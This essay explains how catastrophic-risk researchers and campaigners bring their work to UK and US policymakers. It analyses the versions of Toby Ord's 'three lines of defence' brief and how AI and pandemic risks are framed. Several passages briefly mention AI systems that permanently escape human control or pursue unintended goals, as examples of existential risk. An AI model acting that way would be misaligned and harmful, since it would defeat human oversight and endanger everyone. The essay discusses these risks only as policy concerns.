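# Bringing catastrophic-risk research to governments and parliaments through briefs, meetings and consultations

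## Who brings catastrophic risk to government, and who receives it

Researchers and campaigners outside government try to get ministers, officials and legislators to act on catastrophic risks before they materialise. The risks are usually engineered pandemics, nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence and extreme natural hazards. Some of this outreach resembles ordinary scientific advice and some is plainly lobbying, and one organisation may do both. It has grown since the mid-2010s, mostly in Britain and the United States. Most of the well-documented cases are British, partly because Parliament publishes the evidence it takes and the government's replies.

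A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national to global scale, far beyond ordinary emergencies. A pandemic like Covid-19 is an example. Academics often use a stricter definition. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reserves the term "global catastrophic risk" for events that could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or change humanity's course, but from which recovery is possible. The Black Death meets the 10 per cent threshold, but Covid-19 falls far short of it, as does the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.4 per cent at the highest estimate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example from an AI system that permanently escapes human control.

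British officials and parliamentarians more often speak of "extreme risks", a broader category. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) applies the term to high-impact events, including regional ones, that would damage many aspects of society and stop the government from meeting its strategic objectives. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the committee that the minimum should be thousands of deaths or tens of thousands of people harmed. A civil servant and a researcher can therefore agree that extreme risks deserve attention when the civil servant is thinking of a long power cut and the researcher of the end of civilisation.

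### The groups

University centres were the first to bring catastrophic-risk research to government. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it did much of the field's foundational conceptual work before closing in 2024. Its researchers also wrote for policymakers, and their *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* sets out the market and political obstacles to handling such risks well. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Sundaram and Mani date to 2011, studies the same risks and takes its findings to officials and parliamentarians. By 2017 CSER was meeting civil servants, submitting evidence to select committees and providing the secretariat of the all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal cross-party group of UK parliamentarians.

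Think tanks followed. Prospect reported that Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther left senior jobs in British central government in November 2019 to set up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). CLTR turns research on AI, biological threats and risk management into recommendations that officials can use, and says it gives government "extra hands". The newest groups are campaigns such as ControlAI, which dates from the 2020s. It briefs legislators and asks them to publicly back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

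The boundaries between these bodies are loose. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer wrote *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* together from the Oxford institute, CSER and CLTR. The field is geographically narrow. Sundaram and Mani searched one large database and found that authors in the US and UK accounted for 64.8 per cent of the field's academic literature there. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to the subject. Their count is rough because much of the field's output circulates as forum posts and shared documents that no database indexes.

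### The recipients

A minister heads all or part of a department, decides its policy and answers for it to Parliament. Ministers mostly decide policy by choosing among options that civil servants have prepared. Civil servants draft the papers and advise ministers on them. They are politically neutral and stay in post when governments change.

The National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified ranking of the dangers facing the country, shows how officials and ministers divide the work. When the Lords committee examined the process, officials in each department wrote the entries, a secretariat in the Cabinet Office (the department that coordinates the others) compiled and standardised them, and senior officials and ministers approved the result. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the secretariat, told the committee that the process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference".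 Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, also wanted the assessment kept separate from ministers' decisions, but he insisted that ministers take responsibility for the final priorities. An outside expert who disputes an estimate will achieve more by meeting the official who writes the entry than by meeting the minister, because the estimate has already shaped the rest of the document by the time the minister sees it.

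Members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords question ministers, propose amendments to bills and vote on them. A government with a Commons majority can defeat any amendment it dislikes, so an ordinary member has influence mainly by getting ministers to take a public position. In 2022, for example, a peer asked in writing whether the government would adopt one think tank's proposals on extreme risk. In its answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government referred in general terms to a wide evidence base that included international practice, recent crises and external reports. Even a vague answer like this puts the government's position on the record, where an outside group can refer back to it later.

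People reach a legislator through a staffer, an aide who reads the correspondence, keeps the diary and decides what is worth the member's time. Most briefs that fail to reach a legislator get no further than the staffer.

Select committees, finally, are groups of parliamentarians who take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations, to which the government replies. The Lords committee on risk planning received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, though it could not compel anything. Select committees are useful to outside groups because they invite them to give evidence. CLTR's head of risk management policy was among the first witnesses when the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which has members from both Houses, took up the same subject in *UK Resilience* (2023).

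In the United States, a legislator can achieve things that only a minister could in Britain. The president and cabinet sit outside Congress and do not control its timetable, so a senator or representative can write a bill, find cosponsors and see it become law without an executive department having proposed it. Congressional committees can rewrite bills, unlike British select committees, and Congress decides how much money each agency gets. Staffers also matter more. A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff, compared with the handful in a British MP's office, and committees have their own specialist staff who draft legislation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of its annual defence bill, requires the federal government to assess such risks and account for them in disaster planning.

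### Why long-range risks lack a sponsor

Farmers defend farm subsidies, and patients and local MPs defend hospitals. No comparable group speaks for the people whom a catastrophe in 2060 might kill. The pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to see the effects of this absence inside a government.

Rosa Hodgkin and Tom Sasse wrote *Managing extreme risks* (July 2022) for the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how government works. They used interviews and a roundtable with officials and outside experts to work out why Britain had prepared so badly for a pandemic. Ministers and officials had known for years that a pandemic was among the gravest risks to the country, but the Treasury had no plan for economic support and the Department for Education had none for closing schools. The public risk register of 2017 suggested that a new infectious disease might cause 100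 deaths. Hodgkin and Sasse attributed the poor preparation to departments struggling to prioritise risks alongside their daily work, weak central coordination, and a lack of testing before a crisis. The missing plans are a matter of fact, but this explanation is more open to question because it was made with hindsight and drew mainly on one crisis, and insiders explaining a failure tend to blame the system.

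Electoral terms are part of the explanation. Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, wondered before the Lords committee whether a democracy could take the long view at all when the issue is "not in my term of office". The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the committee that any one major risk will probably not materialise during a given government, so preparing for it is unlikely to benefit that government, and voters may see the money as wasted. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 2 per cent chance of striking during a minister's two years in post and 5 per cent over a five-year parliament, but 39 per cent over half a century. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, told the Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that British risk planning had rarely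 looked beyond two years.

Urgent business also crowds out attention to catastrophic risk. In *Boris Johnson's government has shown how it handles risk*, Hodgkin wrote that ministers and officials absorbed in short-term priorities seemed to prefer hoping that threats would not materialise. CLTR's founders said they started the organisation because of this problem.

Prevention is also hard to fund, because when it works it produces nothing visible, and it competes with spending that does. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the Lords committee that no resilience minister would ever have the rank to make a prime minister and chancellor spend on "something that is not happening". The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, adds to the difficulty by discounting future benefits. At 3.5 per cent a year, the standard rate at the time of the inquiry, £1 million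 of damage avoided thirty years from now counts as roughly £356,000 today. However, the committee also cited an estimate that the benefits of reducing disaster risk are about four times the cost on average. That average is based on disasters that happen often enough to be counted, and it applies only loosely to an event that has never happened.

Responsibility is also split among departments. Britain assigns each risk to a "lead government department", which handles planning, response and recovery (UK Government, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*). This model suits a flood much better than a pandemic, which closes schools, strains public finances and fills hospitals all at once. Professional Security reported that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found nobody in government had the job of forming an overall view of such whole-system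 risks. *Government needs 'fundamental culture change' to risk management after Covid* (Dunton, 2022) reports the institute's finding that the Cabinet Office secretariat was supposed to act as referee but had no power to audit departments' plans.

Critics of this arrangement disagree about how to fix it. The Lords committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. Hodgkin and Sasse would leave daily risk management with departments, make each department's top official explicitly responsible for contingency planning, and strengthen the centre's power to check on departments. Ministers have moved partway towards the second proposal. According to the UK Government (2025), a single ministerial committee has overseen medium- and long-term resilience since July 2024 and the Cabinet Office now co-leads on every whole-system risk, but the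 lead departments remain. An outside group with a proposal on pandemics therefore still has to approach at least two parts of government, and persuading one may not be enough.

Most of these obstacles are about incentives, which limits how much information can help. Pandemics had been in the top tier of British security risks for a decade before 2020, so ministers already knew that one was possible. But the right official might not have known that the plan covered little besides influenza.

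### From research to implementation

A proposal from outside government usually has to go through five steps. Researchers identify a danger and something to do about it. Someone condenses this into a policy brief, a document of one to a few pages that gives a decision-maker the problem, the evidence and a recommendation. The group making the proposal then gets the brief to someone with some power over the matter. That person commits to a specific action (the "ask"), and officials carry it out.

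Research can fail to persuade officials because experts' estimates differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, with volcanic eruptions contributing 1 in 10,000. Mani and a colleague replied that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption could be as high as 1 in 6. The two volcanic figures describe different outcomes, but an official who sees both may well dismiss them.

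A brief fails when its reader has no power to do what it requests, for example when it asks a backbench MP to rewrite a classified risk assessment. Contact fails when it gets no further than a staffer, or when outsiders cannot see what they need to correct. Hodgkin points out that research with far more realistic pandemic estimates existed before 2020 but never entered the government's closed assessment process.

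Commitments are often vague, and the ministers who make them move on. Even a firm commitment can fail during implementation. The 2018 biological security strategy set up a cross-government board that was to report to a subcommittee of the National Security Council. The UK Government disbanded the subcommittee in July 2019, about half a year before Covid-19 reached Britain. It later accepted the Lords committee's recommendation to restore such a body.

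Timing affects all of these links. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things that normally develop separately come together: a problem that people in power recognise, a worked-out solution, and a political mood that favours action. He called the short period when this happens a policy window. A crisis can open one without warning, while a budget, a scheduled review or a change of government opens one on a date that outsiders can plan for. Kingdon thought a group must have its solution ready beforehand, because there is no time to develop one once the window opens.

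CLTR's founders left government weeks before the first cases of Covid-19. Dannreuther told Prospect that people often knew little about extreme risks at the time, and that the pandemic then gave many more of them personal experience of one. In 2021 the government promised a national resilience strategy and asked the public for evidence. By July 2022 the strategy was overdue, and officials told the Institute for Government that senior people had not made it a priority. According to Hodgkin, the candidates then running to succeed Boris Johnson were failing to talk seriously about long-term risks.

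## How research is cut down to a short brief

A research paper usually starts with earlier work and method, then gives its findings, and leaves policy to the last paragraphs. An official reads it for the policy and may have only a few minutes, so the writer of a brief has to put the policy first and cut most of the paper. What to cut depends on which decision the brief is for, so the writer has to choose that decision before starting to write.

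### The parts of a brief

A brief works best when it focuses on one decision that a single person or team has the power to make. For example, the Cabinet Office secretariat that compiles the National Security Risk Assessment can act on "Add coronaviruses to the next assessment", but no single team can act on "Prepare better for pandemics" if several departments share that responsibility. Good proposals get lost when nobody is responsible for the problem, as Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues observe in *How to save the world*, a 2025 handbook from the European Leadership Network, a pan-European group of serving and former leaders. They add that a measure can make sense for the whole system but fall outside the mandate of the ministry that receives it.

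In 2014 the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group in Oxford, published a brief called *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, which warned of catastrophes from synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial intelligence. Its summary called for research, assessment, monitoring and guidance at a global level, but named no one to do this except "we". A British minister could have agreed with all of it and still had no specific decision to make. The breadth may have suited a first attempt to interest governments in the subject, and the group offered its policy proposals only as starting points.

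The recommendation goes at the top of the brief because many readers stop early, and those who continue can judge whether each fact supports it. Without a recommendation, the brief becomes background reading that nobody has to answer.

The brief next gives only the evidence needed to support the recommendation. If it asks for a review of how government estimates the size of an epidemic, it need only compare the public risk register's figure of 100 deaths from a new infectious disease with the tens of thousands that Covid-19 caused in Britain in its first year. Estimates of the chance of human extinction would not strengthen that case, and they would give a sceptical reader something to dispute. The brief still needs at least one fact that an official can use to defend the proposal to a superior.

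Officials cannot put a proposal to a minister without saying what it would cost and which department would run it. If the brief leaves this out, someone in government has to work it out, and a busy team may not bother. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for researchers at CSER, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes go further and suggest that anyone who asks for more resources for one thing could also recommend fewer for another. Outside groups seldom want to do this, because it makes an enemy of whoever would lose the money.

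A brief should also say what its author does not know. Rios Rojas and colleagues warn that officials may mistake someone's estimate for the result of quantitative analysis, and they advise researchers to label estimates clearly and check that policymakers have understood them. The danger is that an official who repeats a figure to a minister, and then hears a very different one from another expert, will be slower to trust the group that supplied the first.

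The last item in the brief is the name of someone who can answer questions, because a single page can't cover everything the Treasury might ask. If no contact is listed, the official will ask someone else or not ask at all. When CSER researchers sent a paper to a House of Lords inquiry on AI, they gave each follow-up question to the team member who knew the subject, and got the co-authors' agreement before replying.

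The right length depends on the reader. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology keeps its briefings on emerging research to four pages. Legislators' offices often want less. Akash Wasil, an adviser on AI policy, took a response of more than 20 pages to congressional offices in 2023 and found that staffers wanted one page and draft legislation. Members of Congress write their own bills, so a draft saves their offices days of work. A British civil servant who receives a draft bill will still have to pass the policy to government lawyers.

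### One proposal in three versions

Toby Ord put the same proposal to British policymakers three times in 2021. It is based on a model from finance called "three lines of defence". In a bank, the departments that take risks manage them day to day, a central risk office checks on the departments, and auditors check on both.

Ord's first line would be eight new units inside government departments, each with two to six civil servants. They would cover AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international work. The second line would be one senior official with an Office for Risk Management of 11 people. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent of government, with 13 staff to audit the system and advise that official. The three lines would have 48 posts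 in total.

Ord sent the earliest version of the proposal, *Three lines of defence*, as evidence to the Lords committee on risk planning in January 2021. The Future of Humanity Institute then published an edition that looks longer, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021), revised for a general policy audience. Ord revised it after the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March, though one sentence still calls the review "upcoming". In June, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) included the proposal in a programme of reforms from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Eight other researchers from Oxford and Cambridge were co-authors.

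| | Ord, written evidence | Ord, working paper | Ord and colleagues, *Future Proof* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One-page summary and five annexes | Two-page summary and five annexes, 33 pages in all | One entry in a summary table, then five pages in a report of about 50 |
| Opens with | The proposed structure | The pandemic and the need to act now | What the government already does well, then the gaps |
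| Senior official | Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks | Chief Risk Officer | Chief Risk Officer |
| Annual cost | £8.26 million, itemised | £8.26 million, itemised | £8.3 million, one figure |
| Chance of existential catastrophe | "Very roughly" one in six, with a note that other experts will differ | "Roughly" one in six, without the note | One in six, as Ord's estimate, in a box of definitions |

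The written evidence is ordered most like a good brief. Its summary page gives the structure, then the funding, then the appointment the government would have to make, and finally the reasons. A peer who stopped halfway down the page would still know what Ord wanted and what it would cost. The working paper has almost the same content, but it opens with three paragraphs about the pandemic and the need for urgency. *Future Proof* presents the proposal on page 7, in a one-page table of the whole programme, but doesn't explain it until page 33.

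The request grew when the job title changed from Deputy National Security Adviser to Chief Risk Officer. The Deputy National Security Adviser would have joined an existing hierarchy, taken over the Cabinet Office's risk team and become responsible for the National Security Risk Assessment. In the working paper, the Chief Risk Officer could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans, which is a much larger request in a system where officials answer to ministers. Ord also wanted the officer's team to be an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that handles emergencies, and ideally a public body at arm's length from government. It is hard to see how one team could be both, and the working paper's two-page summary doesn't mention the difficulty. *Future Proof* keeps the officer's powers but leaves out the passage on why the officer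 must be very senior and independent of politics.

#### What the money covers

Of the £8.26 million, £4.12 million would pay for the three lines themselves and £4.14 million would go into a fund for first changes, such as a biosecurity liaison officer and a team of experts to run mock cyberattacks. Ord describes the total as the price of an "MVP" without explaining the abbreviation. It stands for minimum viable product, start-up jargon for the smallest version that works.

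Several of the largest ideas in the annexes have no cost estimate, including free computing power for AI safety researchers, genetic sequencing of undiagnosed infections in the NHS, a research fund, and most of the work on the electricity grid. Ord says this in the annexes, where he leaves the costing to the new units, but the summaries do not mention it. Five months after the written evidence, *Future Proof* put the cost of the computing fund at £35 million a year, more than four times the cost of everything in the original total. The cost of another item grew almost tenfold, from £538,000 in the working paper to £5 million for a new authority to regulate the safety of defence software.

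*Future Proof* also omits the breakdown. Its table gives £8.3 million for the three lines, with separate costs for the mock-attack team, the defence software authority and several AI measures. In the working paper, the £4.14 million fund was meant to pay for those measures. A Treasury official would have to open the working paper to find out whether the £8.3 million still includes the fund. If it does, anyone who adds up the table counts most of the fund twice.

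The working paper also omits the footnotes in the written evidence that explain how Ord arrived at the staff costs: salaries from civil service pay bands, office costs at 40 per cent of salary and staff costs, and an employer's pension contribution of 2.32 per cent. The pension figure is a mistake, because 2.32 per cent is the rate at which members of the civil service scheme build up their pensions, and departments were then paying in more than a quarter of salary. Correcting it would add about a fifth to the cost of each post. The error matters little at this scale, but only a reader of the version with footnotes could have caught it. The written evidence, in turn, omits a £202,000 programme to stress-test computer systems, which the working paper restores. Without that programme, the defence measures described in the written evidence come to about £1.43 million, although the stated total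 is £1.63 million.

#### What happened to the one-in-six figure

Ord took the figure from his book *The Precipice*. In the written evidence, he says he "estimates" it, and beside the full table of risks he adds that the numbers are rough and personal and that other experts will differ. In the working paper, he says he "calculates" it. The table's caption there still includes the word "rough", but the note about other experts is gone. These small edits, perhaps made by someone who only wanted smoother prose, all make the figure look more certain than Ord had said it was.

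A bigger loss is that the summary sentence, in both versions that have one, omits how much each risk contributes. It attributes the one-in-six chance to risks such as pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear conflict and AI, so an official would reasonably suppose that each contributes a substantial share. Ord's table puts unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, but nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. AI therefore makes up more than half of the total, and nuclear war and climate change together about 1 per cent. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate for nuclear war but thinks his estimate for AI is much too high would arrive at a far lower total.

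*Future Proof* handles this better than either earlier text. It attributes the estimate to Ord by name and puts it in a box of definitions, separate from the argument for the three lines. That argument relies on Covid-19 and on the lack of anyone to check departments' plans, both of which officials could verify for themselves.

#### What the last version gained

Shortening a text for a new reader sometimes means adding to it. *Future Proof* concedes that the three lines might create an isolated institution, and offers a cheaper alternative, which is to extend the remit of the National Audit Office, which already examines public spending, to cover the third line. This would keep the auditing but lose the specialist knowledge of extreme risks. *Future Proof* also calls the plan flexible, and instead of listing the eight units it gives one example, a unit for the electricity grid, and links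 to the working paper for the rest. An official who likes the idea but cannot get 48 posts approved therefore has a fallback, which neither of Ord's earlier versions offers.

Some cuts had more to do with the audience than with length. Ord had told the Lords committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that some 20 people had expressed interest in leading or staffing the new bodies. The working paper does not mention this offer, which addresses two objections a minister might raise, cost and recruitment, but also raises the question of who would be paying for a public watchdog.

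None of the versions includes evidence that the three lines model works. Ord calls it best practice in industry, but the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks after the financial crisis, concluded in 2013 that it had given them a misplaced sense of security. A sentence explaining why the model would work better in government would have strengthened the proposal more than the table of extinction risks did. Later in 2021, the Lords committee did recommend a government chief risk officer.

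### Two guides and what they rest on

Most advice on writing for policymakers comes from people who have done it and believe that it worked. Rios Rojas and colleagues, who wrote the CSER guide, are unusually open about this. They surveyed nine CSER experts, interviewed six, and held a two-hour focus group with 26. They also interviewed one intermediary between science and government and one policymaker, who was affiliated with CSER. Nearly everything in the guide therefore comes from people who send briefs rather than receive them. The six case studies are all engagements that CSER regards as successful, so they can't show whether unsuccessful ones used the same methods.

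The guide's checklist also draws on one scientific paper, a systematic review by Kathryn Oliver and Paul Cairney of the advice that others have given to academics. The review can show which tips people repeat most often, but not whether they work.

The guide advises researchers to ask their contacts which format would be most useful, such as a longer report with a one-page briefing, and to have someone from outside the discipline check the text for jargon. It strongly recommends testing recommendations on former civil servants or advisers before sending them, which might have caught Ord's "MVP" or the proposed officer who would be both inside and outside government. It leaves open whether CSER should join fewer policy processes and understand them better, or join as many as possible and learn from taking part in many.

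Kinninmont and colleagues wrote their handbook for a wider public, mainly younger Europeans who work on nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or new technologies. It came out of two years of meetings, mentoring and interviews with former officials and diplomats, and mostly covers the politics around a proposal. They name five obstacles, including vested interests and short-termism, and six kinds of response, ranging from new ideas to treaties and economic incentives.

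Some of the handbook rests on research about risks and institutions. It cites a 2022 study which suggested that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could cause 5 billion deaths, mostly through its effects on food, and a count of 86 national constitutions that protect future generations in some way. For persuasion, the handbook relies on testimony. Stefanie Babst, a former deputy assistant secretary-general of NATO, says in one interview that experts must explain why a long-term projection matters now, because no politician is interested in food security 40 years ahead. Her remark carries more weight than most of the CSER material because she has been on the receiving end of expert advice, but it is still one person's recollection.

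Babst wants a reason to act today, and the CSER guide suggests finding one by looking for the next fixed date in the official calendar. Its example is an expert on bioweapons who offers advice to the Biological Weapons Convention in July because the member states meet every December. In a brief for that meeting, the expert can request action in December even if the danger is decades away.

Neither guide reports a trial in which researchers sent different briefs to comparable groups of policymakers and measured the results. Some of the advice, such as avoiding unfamiliar abbreviations, hardly needs one, since readers cannot act on a term they do not understand. Claims about how people respond do need testing, such as the one by Rios Rojas and colleagues that policymakers often respond well to numbers.

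### Whether a short brief misleads

Researchers often object that one page is too short for an honest account of an uncertain subject. Qualifications are cut first because sentences read well without them, and what remains sounds more certain than the author is. The history of the one-in-six figure partly supports this objection. Ord's strongest caveat appeared in the first version but not the second. However, the second version was no shorter, so lack of space cannot explain the omission, and "my own estimate; other experts differ widely" would have taken only half a line.

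Research groups usually put the brief on top of a fuller document: a page for the minister, a few pages for the official who advises on it, and the complete paper for anyone who wants to check. Ord's written evidence has this form. A committee member who doubted the £8.26 million could check its breakdown, down to the salary of a single post. Layering also lets one group serve several readers without writing them contradictory papers.

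Layers work less well when the caveat is in one that the reader never opens. Even in the written evidence, the note that Ord expected other experts to disagree is in the second annex, while the summary page has only the words "very roughly". Links between layers can also fail. *Future Proof* refers readers to the working paper for more information, but that version lacks the note, so an official could have followed every link without seeing it.

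So a caveat has to be on the first page if it could change the decision. By that standard, the one-in-six figure did less harm than its critics might expect, because the proposal didn't depend on it. *Future Proof* puts the cost of Covid-19 at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. At £8.26 million a year, the three lines would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of another loss that large by about 1 in 36,000. This calculation assumes the reform would have some effect, which nobody had shown, but officials could accept it whatever they thought about human extinction.

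The summary page gave a total of £8.26 million without saying that this left out the most expensive recommendations. A minister who approved that amount based on the page would soon have received requests to pay for the computing fund, the sequencing programme and the grid. One more sentence disclosing the omission might have made the proposal harder to sell, but the minister needed that information to decide.

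## How the risk is framed for officials and politicians

Many researchers work on catastrophic risk because they care about people who will live centuries from now, or because they think humanity might not survive this century. An official who reads their brief may share neither concern. A group that wants the government to screen orders for synthetic DNA could describe screening as a duty to future generations, a form of insurance, a security measure, a boost for British biotechnology or a way to avoid extinction. All five could be true, but each appeals to different people and makes some requests easier to grant than others.

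### What policymakers already think

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies and non-governmental organisations. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others. This gave them access to very senior people, but probably favoured those who were already interested in the subject. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and ran from late 2019 into 2020, so Covid-19 arrived partway through.

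Most interviewees readily accepted that a catastrophe was possible and doubted that existing arrangements would cope with one. In late 2019, a senior government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with homeland security after September 11. Nathan and Hyams compare this to climate policy, where senior people accept the science but still do not act on it.

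The interviewees tended to treat catastrophic risk as a practical problem. When asked about future threats, several soon turned to what they could achieve by extending existing work. A leading AI policymaker said it was hard to have a meaningful conversation "when talking in very general terms". Some distrusted systems designed from scratch. The idea of a commissioner for future generations, which academics often recommend, did not come up naturally in the interviews.

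They blamed inaction partly on economic and military competition between states, and partly on the same short-term pressures that British witnesses described to the House of Lords committee. One interviewee compared legislators to single parents with three jobs. Vocabulary was another obstacle. When a health ministry asks for "preparedness" money, the treasury will ask what that means and what return it brings, and budget officials have no standard definition to use.

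Interviewees differed on the term "global catastrophic risk". One said it "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to what officials already do. Another hoped that within a few years he could use the term with a four-star general without being taken for "a doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams concluded that familiar language about risk assessment was more likely to persuade policymakers, while the language of catastrophe might help raise public awareness. They do not claim that their 16 interviewees represent policymakers in general, and only a few of them commented on the term. The interviews also predate the public debate about AI and extinction that began in 2023.

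### Five framings and what they ask for

In a short 2021 article promoting *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues use four of the five framings on a single page. They end with the duty to future generations, writing that Britain owes action to people who died in the past and in the pandemic and "to those who are yet to come". This framing best suits requests for institutions that make legislators consider later generations, but it does little to help a treasury decide how much to spend this year.

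Ord and colleagues mainly frame the article around resilience, writing that "Britain needs an insurance policy for the most extreme risks we face." Insurance suggests a modest regular payment against a large loss, which fits their request to put extreme risks at the centre of the planned National Resilience Strategy. The comparison works well for disasters that a country survives but badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a payout. Taken literally, it also favours preparing for a disaster over preventing one. Ord and colleagues do ask for prevention, including the DNA screening, but they justify it more by the danger of an engineered pandemic than by the insurance metaphor.

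The article also offers ministers something they could announce before the next election. It presents controls on synthetic DNA as a natural area for British leadership, because Britain was already a leader in "biofoundries", laboratories that rapidly design and test genetically reprogrammed organisms. But a government attracted mainly by leadership in biotechnology may lose interest if the industry says the rules are slowing it down.

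The article also states the risk of extinction outright, comparing Ord's one-in-six estimate to Russian roulette. This framing can justify much larger requests than the others can, but the requests in the article are moderate and would make sense to a reader who rejected the estimate.

National security is the article's least-used framing, although it is common in Washington. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as the three most prominent in American debate on AI policy. Akash Wasil, the adviser who took his proposals to congressional offices in 2023, told staffers he worked on "global security risks from advanced AI". He describes the meetings under a forum name in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath.

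In a later review of that dialogue, Wasil wrote that the security point was now well established and no longer worth emphasising. He also said it can backfire, because Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by making sure that the United States develops it before its adversaries do. An official who hears only that AI matters for national security may therefore conclude that the country should build it faster. Wasil thinks this response fails for AI because a misaligned system, one that its makers cannot control, is dangerous whoever builds it. Advocates have to explain misalignment explicitly, since the word "security" does not convey it. But Wasil advises making the case in terms of American interests, because US officials will judge even an international agreement mainly by what it does for the United States.

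### Baum's case for leaving out the far future

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, accepts that the far future matters enormously. But in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), he asks how often anyone needs that argument to get something done. He defines the far future as anything beyond the next several thousand years, and cites evidence that most people care little even about times much nearer than that. In one study, people discounted lives saved 20 years ahead at 25 per cent a year and lives saved 100 years ahead at 8 per cent. At those rates, one life saved today is worth about 87 saved in 20 years, or 2,200 in a century.

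Baum reviewed eight categories of catastrophe, from pandemics and war to physics experiments and contact with extraterrestrials, and asked when each could happen. Nearly all could happen soon enough to harm people alive today or their children. The exceptions, such as the gradual warming of the Sun, are far in the future. A politician who cares only about the present population therefore already has a reason to reduce most of these risks.

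Baum then looked for reasons that would appeal to someone with no interest in catastrophes. Some measures have "co-benefits", meaning benefits unrelated to the catastrophe. An energy-efficient building saves its owner money, and a good public health system deals with outbreaks of every size. Other measures can be "mainstreamed", or built into work already under way, as when a coastal town includes protection against storm surges in its ordinary planning. Baum concluded that people could reduce a large portion of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without reference to the far future. He based this judgement on his survey and left estimates of how much risk each measure would remove for later work.

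One objection is that this approach hides the motive. An official who funds a programme for its everyday health benefits may feel used on learning that its supporters were thinking about human extinction. Baum thinks it is courteous to consider what other people care about, and disrespectful to expect them to drop everything because some researchers conclude that the far future matters more. That is a fair answer if the everyday benefits are real and the group admits its other reasons when asked. The name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk already makes those reasons fairly clear.

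The more serious objection is that officials who choose measures for their everyday benefits will favour those that help most in ordinary years, which steers policy towards milder risks. A pandemic programme justified by winter flu will pay for vaccines and hospital beds before DNA synthesis screening, which does nothing about winter flu. Britain's pandemic planning before 2020 concentrated on influenza and left the country exposed to Covid-19.

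Baum's list of demanding measures supports this objection. It includes giving up a dangerous technology altogether, immediate nuclear disarmament and permanently closing the borders of island countries against disease. He thought they might be justifiable only by their benefits to the far future, and recommended starting with the easy measures. AI is an especially awkward case. Baum suggests that an AI designed to be friendly to humanity would appeal even to people who do not worry about AI, because it could help with other problems. But that benefit comes from building the AI, so an official persuaded by it has a reason to want it built quickly.

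The objection has less force against Baum's point about timing, because a group can warn of catastrophe without appealing to the far future. If an AI system could kill everyone alive today within a few decades, a politician who cares only about present constituents has reason enough to support a ban.

### Whether to say "extinction"

Advocates disagree about how openly to make that argument. In his 2023 meetings, Wasil included loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) in a longer list of threats and rarely made it his main point. He later said he would "probably emphasize" it more if he did the meetings again. He had expected staffers to dismiss the idea as science fiction, but some told him they already worried about it.

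Wasil uses "high-directness advocacy" to mean telling people what one believes rather than what will be well received, and complains that colleagues in AI policy discouraged it. He also admits that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct. His regret is weak evidence that directness works, because he never compared the two approaches on similar sets of offices. Many staffers who took extinction seriously were content to let someone else deal with it, so a more forceful account of the danger might have changed their opinions but not their plans.

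ControlAI, the British campaign group, has been direct about extinction risk from the start. The statement it asks parliamentarians to support begins by noting that leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction. It then says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) would compromise national and global security. It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. When ControlAI showed the text to some staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI's policy adviser García Martínez, reports that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

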